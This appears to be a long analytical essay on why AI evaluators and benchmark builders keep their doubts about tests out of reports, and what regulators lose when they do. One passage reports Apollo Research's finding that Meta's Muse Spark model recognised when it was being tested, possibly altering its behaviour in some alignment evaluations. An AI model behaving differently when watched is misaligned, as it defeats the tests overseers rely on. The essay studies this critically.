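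Checks like this are slow and expensive. Participants spent a total of over 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, developers had released newer models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design. The findings apply to novices using models from mid-2025, and may not hold for trained biologists or people with better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using the findings to estimate the worst case, which a company most needs to know before it releases a model.

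## Do practitioners know that their colleagues share their doubts?

The red-teamers, auditors and benchmark developers who expressed doubts in interviews may have thought that most of their colleagues trusted the tests. If so, that mistaken belief explains part of the silence in published reports, and practitioners might speak up if they learned what their colleagues think. The best evidence is a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Respondents underestimated how many colleagues shared some of their criticisms, but the survey's best-known result about benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears.

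### A mistake about others, or a choice about what to say

In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published studies of pluralistic ignorance (a majority's mistaken belief that it is a minority) among students at Princeton University. They asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students in all four class years rated their own comfort lower than they rated the average student's, so they had overestimated how comfortable their peers were. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another.

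*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes these studies and an earlier one with a similar result. In the earlier study, almost two-thirds of students said getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought one of those two represented the general attitude on campus.

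Such mistakes can change what people believe. Men in Prentice and Miller's research gradually moved their attitudes towards the position they wrongly thought the average student held. A new evaluator who thinks everyone else trusts a benchmark might lose a well-founded doubt in the same way.

The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification (publicly stating a view one does not hold) to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), people choose a public position by adding up two benefits. One is reputation, which grows as more people publicly take the same side. The other is integrity, which shrinks as the public position moves further from the private one.

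Suppose an evaluator doubts a test. Praising it would earn her 5 units of goodwill and criticising it would earn her 2, but she values honesty as much as 2 units of goodwill. She praises the test, because 5 is more than 2 + 2. If enough colleagues criticise the test to raise the goodwill from criticism to 4, she criticises it too without having changed her private opinion, because 4 + 2 is more than 5.

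Evaluators can deliberately misstate their own views (preference falsification) without misjudging what their colleagues think (pluralistic ignorance), and the reverse is also possible. An evaluator who knows that the whole team doubts a test may still praise it to keep a client. Another may never have said anything false about the test but wrongly assume that colleagues trust it.

Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, because people who hide their views mislead each other. Kuran argued in *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

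Silence can have the same effect without any dishonesty. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) gives the example of a difficult lecture after which nobody asks a question. Each confused student takes the silence to mean that the others understood. A researcher who reads many benchmark papers that don't discuss validity could likewise wrongly conclude that their authors have no doubts about it.

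### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, report a survey designed to detect such mistakes. 480 people completed it between May and June 2022. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people they counted as meeting that condition.

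The survey had 32 statements about controversies in the field. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or decline to take a side. The published percentages leave out those who declined. Respondents then predicted what share of qualifying respondents would agree or weakly agree with each statement, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40%, and so on). To calculate an average prediction, Michael and colleagues scored each band at its midpoint, so a guess of 80–100% counted as 90%.

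Of the respondents who took a side, 88% agreed with the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks", but the average prediction was 65%. 67% agreed that most published NLP research is of "dubious scientific value", 19 points more than respondents had predicted on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to voice their views in public, or that people may see those who do as unrepresentative.

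Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, while those who were slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5 points.

The benchmark result does not quite fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance. Respondents predicted 65% agreement on average, so they typically expected most of their colleagues to agree, though they underestimated how many did. Few people who expect that much support will feel alone. The result on dubious science comes closer, since respondents on average expected an even split when two-thirds agreed.

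### What the questions asked, and whom

Michael and colleagues conclude that the community "greatly overestimates its own belief in the usefulness of benchmarks". This goes further than their question, which was about excessive focus on benchmarks. A researcher can believe that a benchmark measures exactly what it should and still think that colleagues focus too much on raising their scores.

Another question, closer to construct validity, was whether text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. While 36% thought so, respondents had predicted 47% on average. Most of those who took a side therefore doubted that such tests could measure understanding, and respondents somewhat underestimated how common this doubt was. But the 11-point gap was about half the gap on benchmark focus, and respondents used their own definitions of "understand".

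"Dubious" was also vague, as some respondents complained. It could mean that research is unsound, or merely that its findings are unimportant or fragile.

The respondents were NLP researchers, 73% of them in academia and 22% in industry. Only 27% listed "resources and evaluation" among their recent specialities. The survey is therefore poor evidence about red-teamers, bias auditors or people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

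The survey may not represent NLP researchers well either. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of Association for Computational Linguistics members, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. People with complaints about the field may also have been more willing to take part. If 64% of the researchers who did not respond would have agreed with the statement about benchmarks, agreement across the whole target group would be 65%, the same as the average prediction.

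Uneven participation probably does not explain every gap. For example, 82% of respondents wanted the field to use more insights from other disciplines, while the average prediction was 53%. Academics were more likely to agree than people in industry, but even in industry 68% did.

### Could poor guessing explain the gap?

Random guesses across the five bands average 50%, so uninformed respondents pull every average prediction towards 50%. Suppose three-eighths of respondents knew that 80–100% of their colleagues would agree about benchmarks, and the rest picked a band at random. The average prediction would be 0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 50 = 65%, which matches the published figure. The average alone therefore can't show whether researchers misjudged their colleagues' views or most of them didn't know what those views were.

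Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this drift towards 50% may explain the overall pattern. The other questions provide a rough check, because random guessing should affect them too.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Share of the distance to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% | 63% |
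| The field focuses too much on larger models | 72% | 58% | 64% |
| The field should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 91% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | 91% |
| Most published research is scientifically dubious | 67% | 48% | Slightly past 50% |

The last column shows how far the average prediction shifted from the true figure towards 50%. The prediction for the benchmark statement shifted the least of the six. Its 23-point gap looks large mainly because 88% is so far from 50%, and guesswork could account for much of it.

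Random guessing is a less convincing explanation for the result on dubious science, because it alone would lower the average from 67% to about 50% only if almost everyone guessed. It is more likely that many respondents underestimated how critical their colleagues were.

Respondents were most clearly mistaken about their colleagues' views of research on making AI models explain themselves. Exactly half thought most of this research was on the wrong track, but on average respondents predicted that only 36% would. Random guesses would have averaged 50%, so respondents must have tended to underestimate how common this view was.

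But respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues thought that NLP research had been good for the world on balance. Some 89% thought so, more than 15 points above what respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion. Researchers can apparently overestimate or underestimate how content their colleagues are, depending on the subject.

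### What researchers have asked since

Nobody appears to have repeated the metasurvey's prediction questions. Michael and colleagues' 2023 conference paper reports the same survey. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of NLP researchers' views, participants brought up the field's benchmarking culture without being asked about it directly. Their views agreed with the metasurvey's results where the two could be compared. This supports the finding that dissatisfaction was common, but not the finding that people underestimated how common it was.

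More recent surveys have covered other subjects. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers what they mean by intelligence and found that 29% considered current language systems intelligent. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024 about whether scientists can reproduce each other's results, and found that views had moved towards better practice.

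If opinions on reproducibility could shift in two years, researchers' beliefs about their colleagues' views may also have changed since 2022. Critics have published many more papers on benchmarks since then, and OpenAI has publicly abandoned a benchmark it helped to build. A researcher who now thinks that nobody else doubts benchmarks has not read much of this criticism. Researchers are more likely to still misjudge their colleagues' views when the doubt concerns an unpublished test or a confidential audit.

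### How one cautious person can silence eight others

People who know that others share their doubts may still wait for someone else to speak first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, and he also applies the idea to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

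Imagine ten evaluators who all doubt the same test. One will say so even if no one else has, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on to the last, who waits for the other nine. When the first person speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only the first person speaks. The second and third people both need two earlier speakers and see only one, and everyone else needs more. The second person's extra caution silences eight others, although the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

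Granovetter warns against inferring a group's preferences from its behavior, because two groups with almost identical preferences can behave very differently. An outsider who saw one critic and nine silent colleagues would probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the team trusted the test.

Under the general condition given in Macy and Evtushenko (2020), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, everyone speaks only if, for each number *L* from 0 to 9, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The second team does not meet this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

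Macy and Evtushenko also simulated groups whose members sometimes acted too early or failed to act when expected, and found that a missing threshold then mattered much less. In the team of ten, the second person might lose patience in a meeting and criticise the test after hearing only one other critic. That would make two critics, and the others could follow. Such accidents have a greater effect in larger groups, so a small evaluation team can't depend on them.

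### When publishing people's views would help

Suppose the second evaluator is waiting for two others to speak first because she thinks most of the team trusts the test and would resent the criticism. She then learns from an anonymous survey that all ten evaluators doubt it. She may now be willing to speak after only one other person. That brings her threshold back to 1, and all ten speak, even if the survey changes no one else's threshold.

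The same survey would not lead her to speak up if she were afraid of her employer or a client. She may already have known that her colleagues agreed with her, but their agreement would not protect her from losing a contract. Her threshold would stay at 2, and eight others would stay silent with her. In Kuran's model, too, people respond to the number they expect to take a side publicly, so colleagues who agree in private but will never say so offer little protection.

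A survey can also fail because nobody wants to go first. If all ten evaluators have a threshold of 1, meaning each will speak only after one colleague has, none of them will start. Publishing their views helps only if it persuades one of them to speak first. It could even discourage criticism if doubters turn out to be rarer than people thought, since someone who expected the support of nine colleagues may keep quiet on learning that only two agree.

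Schroeder and Prentice tested whether correcting such mistakes changes behaviour. They assigned groups of new Princeton students to one of two discussions about alcohol. Some learned that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, and talked about why. The others discussed how to make responsible personal decisions. Four to six months later, students from the first discussion reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05.

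The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05) and came from the 143 of 452 students who completed the follow-up. The analysis also treated students as independent, although they attended in groups with people they lived near and might drink with, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

The two groups of students did not differ in how comfortable they thought the average student was with drinking. Over the term, students' estimates moved closer to their own views, whichever discussion they had attended. Schroeder and Prentice therefore suggest that learning about the mistake weakened the pressure to conform, rather than giving students a new idea of what was normal. If the same is true of evaluators, a survey could help even if they soon forgot the exact percentages.

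However, a student can drink less without anyone noticing, while an evaluator's employer can see when they criticise a test in a report. The experiment is better evidence that a survey could relieve pressure from colleagues than that it could overcome pressure from a manager.

The metasurvey published people's true views, so anyone in the field could read in 2022 that 88% of respondents saw too much focus on benchmarks. Three years later, developers still highlighted benchmarks in most of the model announcements that Baack and colleagues read. This doesn't fairly test whether publishing doubts changes practice, because most of the respondents were academics and did not write company announcements. But a company that wants to advertise a high score can do so even if everyone on its staff knows that the others have doubts.

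## Why do practitioners keep using methods they doubt?

Even when evaluators know that their colleagues share their doubts about a test, they may keep using it and leave those doubts out of their reports for any of four reasons. They may need to use the same test as everyone else. They may expect to suffer for speaking out. Their organisation may run the test to satisfy outsiders but make its decisions on other grounds. Or they may have reasonably decided that the test, though imperfect, is good enough for the job.

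Each explanation predicts that something different would change their behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change practitioners' behaviour |
|---|---|
| Coordination on a shared yardstick | Rivals commit to a better test at the same time |
| Penalties for speaking | People can speak anonymously, move to another job or rely on legal protection |
| Formal compliance kept apart from real decisions | Outsiders stop asking for the test, or start checking whether its results affect decisions |
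| Reasonable use of an imperfect measure | A better test becomes available at a tolerable cost |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Fear of punishment can explain why someone keeps quiet about a poor test's faults, but not why the company chose the test. The need for a shared measure can explain why the test is used, though it isn't a reason to keep quiet about the faults.

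### Waiting for the other laboratory to switch

Suppose two laboratories use an old test, and both know of a better one. Each has to choose a test without knowing which one the other will choose. The table shows what one laboratory gains from each choice.

| | The other keeps the old test | The other switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old test | 2 | 2 |
| Switch to the better test | 0 | 3 |

The old test is worth 2 to a laboratory whichever test other laboratories use, because it can always compare its new model with its own earlier ones. A laboratory that adopts the better test alone gets nothing from it, because there are no other scores to compare with its own.

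If the probability that the other laboratory will switch is *p*, switching yields 3*p* on average and staying yields 2. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A laboratory that is 60% sure its rival will switch expects 1.8 from switching, so it keeps the old test.

Suppose two laboratories each get a benefit of 2 if both use an old test and 3 if both switch to a new one. Neither gains by switching alone, so both may keep using the old test even when both know it is worse and each knows that the other knows it. Once both have switched, neither gains by going back. An anonymous survey of their staff would help only if it made each laboratory more confident that the other would switch.

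*Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, The Markup's 2024 investigation of popular benchmarks, includes a similar explanation from Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He wrote that many benchmarks are poor, but a popular one is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with previous ones.

Researchers also have reviewers to satisfy. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, ask why researchers write so many language-processing papers in pursuit of record scores when the practice is so unpopular. They blame a lack of leadership and "iffy" reviewing. Both would make it harder for the field to change tests. An author who uses an unfamiliar test may get a reviewer who wants the familiar score, and without a leader, no one can assure authors that the others will switch too.

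Laboratories can often avoid this problem by running both tests. Suppose this lets a laboratory compare itself with a rival that uses either test, but reduces its payoff by 0.5. It then gets 2.5 if the rival switches and 1.5 if not, which beats staying with the old test if *p* is above 50%. If running both reduces the payoff by only 0.1, *p* only has to be above 10%. Laboratories should therefore find it easier to move to a cheap automated test than to an expensive trial with human participants.

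Cost seems to affect which tests people choose. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter complains that many people test programming ability with simpler, less meaningful benchmarks because SWE-bench is complicated and expensive to run. He works on AI that supports patients, and has tried without success to get backing for a benchmark that tests whether a model's writing is emotionally appropriate. He says people take less interest in an ability because it has no benchmark, and then see less reason to build one.

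Coordination poorly explains which benchmarks companies put in their launch announcements. Companies that strongly wanted common benchmarks would settle on a few, but Baack and colleagues found that most of those highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements. OpenAI also stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified without waiting for its rivals, and the replacement it recommended turned out to be faulty too. In the two-laboratory game, a better test exists and everyone can recognise it, but neither was true in this case.

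Researchers can share a test without advertising their results. Church and Kordoni write that participants in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of text-search systems, sign a form that forbids them from explicitly advertising their results. The participants appreciate the principle but find it hard not to boast.

### What speaking can cost an employee

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to Vox's description, quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in a legal commentary, note that the terms would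 have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz quotes a statement in which OpenAI made an exception for agreements where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

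Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

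All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working for either company. AIWI, an organisation concerned with whistleblowing in AI, reports that he still works there and runs a research team. So signing did not always end a career, though the people at OpenAI may have had more to fear.

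The letter is about the risks of AI and mentions no particular evaluation, but its signatories say that companies have non-public information about the limitations of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures, which is the kind of thing evaluators learn. The letter is good evidence that some staff feared retaliation, but not evidence that any of them had hidden a doubt about a test.

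OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. AIWI calls it the first frontier AI company to do so, and says that Anthropic later released a policy on breaches of its own safety rules. But an employee who is free to criticise the company may still have to keep its information confidential, and an evaluator's most specific doubts usually rest on unpublished results. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were asking to be released from such restrictions, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

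People at OpenAI have also lost their jobs in disputed circumstances since the letter. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three more people that autumn. They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information.

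Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of the remaining staff probably can't either. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that this uncertainty discourages people from speaking. If so, a justified dismissal could silence an evaluator almost as effectively as an unfair one.

Penalties explain much less about academics who build benchmarks, because some of them criticise benchmarks under their own names. Rowan Zellers was lead author on HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which a model picks the most plausible next event, and told The Markup that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". Maarten Sap, who helped create a benchmark for toxic language, called the field's yardsticks "pretty fundamentally broken".

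### Yann LeCun and Llama 4

Yann LeCun criticised Meta's published test results as he was leaving his job as the company's chief AI scientist. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, which The Decoder summarised in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said of the language model Llama 4, "Results were fudged a little bit." He said the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

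A company can make a model look much better, without changing any scores, by reporting the best score on each test from different versions of the model. Suppose one version gets 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another gets the reverse. The company can advertise 80% in both, although neither version achieved that.

Part of this was public long before LeCun spoke. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it also entered a version in LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta, when asked, said it was experimenting with different versions and had optimised this one for chat. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" but had not said that the results did not apply to the downloadable model.

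Meta's firmest denial was of a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, as saying that the company had not done this and never would. That can be true even if Meta picked a different version for each test. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. After LeCun's interview, Meta did not immediately respond to the news site Benzinga's request for comment.

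The case fits the penalties explanation only loosely. LeCun did wait until he was leaving, but he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was probably not among those responsible for the results. He had also fallen out with the company's leadership and was starting a business based on a rival approach to AI. And he accused the team of misleading reporting, which is worse than using a benchmark one doubts and can happen even when the benchmarks are good.

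LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If that is right, publishing misleading scores can also hurt a career, at least when others find out.

### Access and fees

Outside evaluators have no equity to lose, but they need access to models to do their work. A developer that disliked a report could give early access to someone else next time, without threatening anyone. METR has acknowledged that it depends on companies' goodwill, and bias auditors depend on clients for data and income.

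This dependence does not always suppress bad news. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it published, in its own blog post, Apollo Research's finding that the model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had observed. Kahn reports that Meta investigated and found early evidence that recognising tests might affect the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment evaluations. Meta concluded that this was "not a blocking concern for release".

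If evaluators stay silent because they depend on developers, those with public funding or many clients should write franker reports than those who rely on one developer. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. It would be difficult because developers may give more access to evaluators they expect to be lenient, so the franker evaluators could differ in ways other than their dependence.

### Procedures that outsiders expect

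In an influential 1977 paper, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt certain procedures because society has come to regard them as the proper way to run a school, a hospital or a company. An organisation that adopts them looks responsible, which helps it get money and avoid criticism even if the procedures have little effect on its work.

Following procedures strictly can get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore often separate their procedures from the work itself, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Staff complete the procedure on paper and use their own judgement in practice. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely because that could expose the difference, and everyone assumes the others are acting in good faith.

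One of their examples is a company that commissions economic analyses. The analyses may reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them. If the company's plans fail, its managers can cite the analyses as proof that they acted prudently.

In this account, people can keep using a method they doubt without lying or fearing punishment. An auditor can complete a bias audit because the law requires one, and the client can file it because filing is customary, without either claiming that it shows the software is fair.

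Some of the interviews fit this account well. The Chinese firm that aimed to be "second least" compliant wanted to satisfy regulators at the lowest cost. The people in charge of the weather software stopped the red-teaming once it exposed a serious flaw, and Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to avoid that kind of inspection.

Using one test in public and another in private is weaker evidence of decoupling, because a company can sensibly use a common test for outsiders and a more relevant one for its own product. A Google spokesman told The Markup that the company used both academic and internal benchmarks, and that it wanted other researchers to be able to put its progress in context. To show decoupling, researchers would need evidence that the public test's results don't affect the company's decisions.

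Researchers told The Markup that big technology companies test extensively for safety and bias, including with the toxic-language benchmark that Sap helped create, even when they leave the scores out of their marketing. If that is right, at least some of this testing was not done for publicity. But the industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed more than a year later said they did not use published benchmarks to judge the safety of real products.

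### When a flawed test is good enough

A test can give inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly. Suppose 16% of the tasks in a programming benchmark are impossible as written. Model A can solve 70% of the fair tasks and model B 60%. Their scores will be 58.8% and 50.4%, both too low, but A still comes first. An engineer who distrusts both scores could still sensibly use them to choose A.

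The ranking is reliable only if the fault affects both models about equally. If model B had memorised the answers to all the impossible tasks, it would score 66.4% and overtake A. Contamination is therefore more serious when comparing models than a fault that lowers every score equally.

A crude test can still catch serious faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and half of those fail the test, along with 5% of the 900 sound models. Of the 95 models that fail, 50 are faulty. A failure therefore raises the chance that a model is faulty from 10% to 53%, which is a good reason to investigate. A pass lowers the chance only to 5.5%, because 50 of the 905 models that pass are faulty. A company would be right to keep using this test, but it shouldn't present a pass as proof of safety.

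A test with serious faults may still be worth running if the only alternative is an untested guess. Zhou and colleagues found that many people could not use the methods they trusted most. Reiter told a journalist that MMLU was full of errors, contaminated and too easy, but suggested a revised version, MMLU-Pro, if the journalist felt he had to report something of that kind. Reiter thought people should measure models' effects on real work instead, but did not expect this to happen soon.

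People can also start with an imperfect test and move on. Church and Kordoni recount that in 2006 IBM began work on a computer to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, using a system designed for TREC's question-answering tests. The system did not work well enough on *Jeopardy!* questions. IBM kept improving it, and in 2011 it beat the two best human players.

This is a good defence of using a flawed test but a poor reason to hide its flaws, because someone who uses a benchmark only to compare two models can say so in the report without undermining the comparison. An evaluator with a reasonable use for a test should therefore be willing to describe that use accurately. The defence no longer applies when a company uses the same score to tell customers that a product is safe.

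### Which explanation fits which group?

A coordination problem best explains why academic researchers keep using benchmarks they doubt. They told Hardy and colleagues that they needed scores on familiar benchmarks to publish. Fear is probably not the reason, since many criticise benchmarks openly. A conference could check this by announcing a date from which reviewers would accept a better test in place of an old one. If authors then switched together, coordination was the problem. If most kept using the old test, they probably found it useful or the new one too expensive.

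The industry developers who publish safety benchmarks but judge products by other means fit the formal compliance explanation better. Reasonable use is still a serious possibility, since public and internal tests can have different purposes. A company's release records could help distinguish between these explanations. If bad scores on published benchmarks sometimes delayed a release, those benchmarks were more than a formality. Staff may still have been afraid to criticise the benchmarks. Researchers could check this by asking the same people again after they had left the company.

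No single explanation fits all red-teamers. Several of the Chinese interviews suggest formal compliance, while Microsoft's red team makes a good case for reasonable use by presenting its work as a search for problems rather than proof of safety. A company's response to a serious finding would be the clearest sign of which explanation applies. Under formal compliance, managers would be expected to narrow or stop the testing, whereas under reasonable use they would be expected to fix the fault or delay the product.

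The law prescribes most of what bias auditors report, which largely explains why they rely on impact ratios. It is less clear why they leave out their doubts. They may fear losing clients, or they may omit what nobody asks for. One test would be for the city to pay the auditors but keep the same form. Reports should then become franker if auditors had feared losing clients, and change little if they had only been leaving out what the form didn't ask for.

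Evaluators of frontier models publish many of their doubts and often explain why they still use a test, as we would expect if they had good reasons for using it. Confidentiality and the need for access to models better explain what they leave out. OpenAI could veto the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but no company could veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The two reports covered different questions, so comparing them would show little about the effect of a veto. A more informative comparison would be between a published report and a draft that the evaluator gave to an independent body before the developer read it.

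## What does oversight lose when the doubts are left out?

An evaluator's doubt matters to a regulator if knowing about it would have changed the regulator's decision. A doubt about how often a test misses dangerous models can change that decision even when every score in the report is correct.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose companies want to release 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A test clears 90% of the safe models. The regulator thinks it also catches 90% of the dangerous ones, but the evaluators who run it privately think it catches only 50%. (These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the true rates for real models.)

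| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 50 |
| All models that pass | 820 | 860 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 10/820 = 1.2% | 50/860 = 5.8% |

If the evaluators are right, a model that passes is almost five times as likely to be dangerous as the regulator believes.

Whether this changes the decision depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 40 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If *p* is the chance of danger, the regulator should allow the release only if 40*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 1/41, or about 2.4%. The regulator would therefore allow the release at an estimate of 1.2% but block it at 5.8%.

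If a dangerous release were only ten times as bad, the limit would be 9.1% and the regulator would allow the release in both cases. If it were 100 times as bad, the limit would be about 1%, and a pass on this test would never be enough. Under either assumption, the regulator loses nothing by not hearing the doubt.

The evaluators' doubt matters even if the regulator doesn't fully share it. A regulator who thought the two catch rates equally likely would expect 30 dangerous models to pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous would then be 30/840, or 3.6%, which is still above the 2.4% limit.

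### Laws that depend on developers' tests

Three sets of rules for the most capable models now rely heavily on tests that developers run or commission.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by trying to make them fail. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter decides what levels of risk it will accept, tests its model, and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the code, independent evaluators should generally test the model too, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified ones and found none. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

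California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't need the state's approval to release the model.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says they take effect on 1 January 2027, and describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law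 Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

Under all three, the developer has a lot of influence over which tests to run and what result would be alarming. A company can therefore follow its own framework and still learn little about its model. The choice of scaffold, for example, can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, as GPT-4 Turbo's scores showed. An evaluator who thought the scaffold was poor would have the information the regulator most needed, which nobody could work out from the score.

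Officials can sometimes ask a company for more than it first provides, but they need a reason to ask. New York City's bias audits have the same weakness, because an auditor can complete the required table without mentioning a doubt about the data.

### The certainty trough

Regulators may trust a test more than its evaluators do simply because they weren't there when the evaluators made it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough*. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident in it and people who know nothing about it to be afraid.

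His graph plots people's uncertainty about a piece of knowledge against their distance from its production. People who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain because they have seen the guesses and compromises involved. Uncertainty is lowest among people who use the knowledge and are committed to the technology, such as programme managers. It is highest among people alienated from the technology or committed to a rival one.

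MacKenzie drew the curve in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States mostly tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. The test results were therefore evidence about wartime accuracy only if several assumptions held, and the specialists who calculated accuracy knew those assumptions. Evaluators have a similar problem when they use a model's test behaviour to predict what it will do for customers.

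A public dispute in 1987 illustrates the middle of the curve. A congressional report alleged that the MX missile was inaccurate and unreliable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Defends MX as Best Missile System in World*, the general who oversaw the programme called it "the finest missile system ever built by man anywhere in the world", but admitted that the Air Force was concerned about the accuracy of recent test shots. Since he was defending his own programme, his words are only weak evidence of how confident he was.

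A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), makes the good objection that the graph puts two different things, closeness to the knowledge and political interest, on one axis. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was a long-standing sceptic of missiles who wanted more money for bombers. His doubts may have had nothing to do with his distance from the test data.

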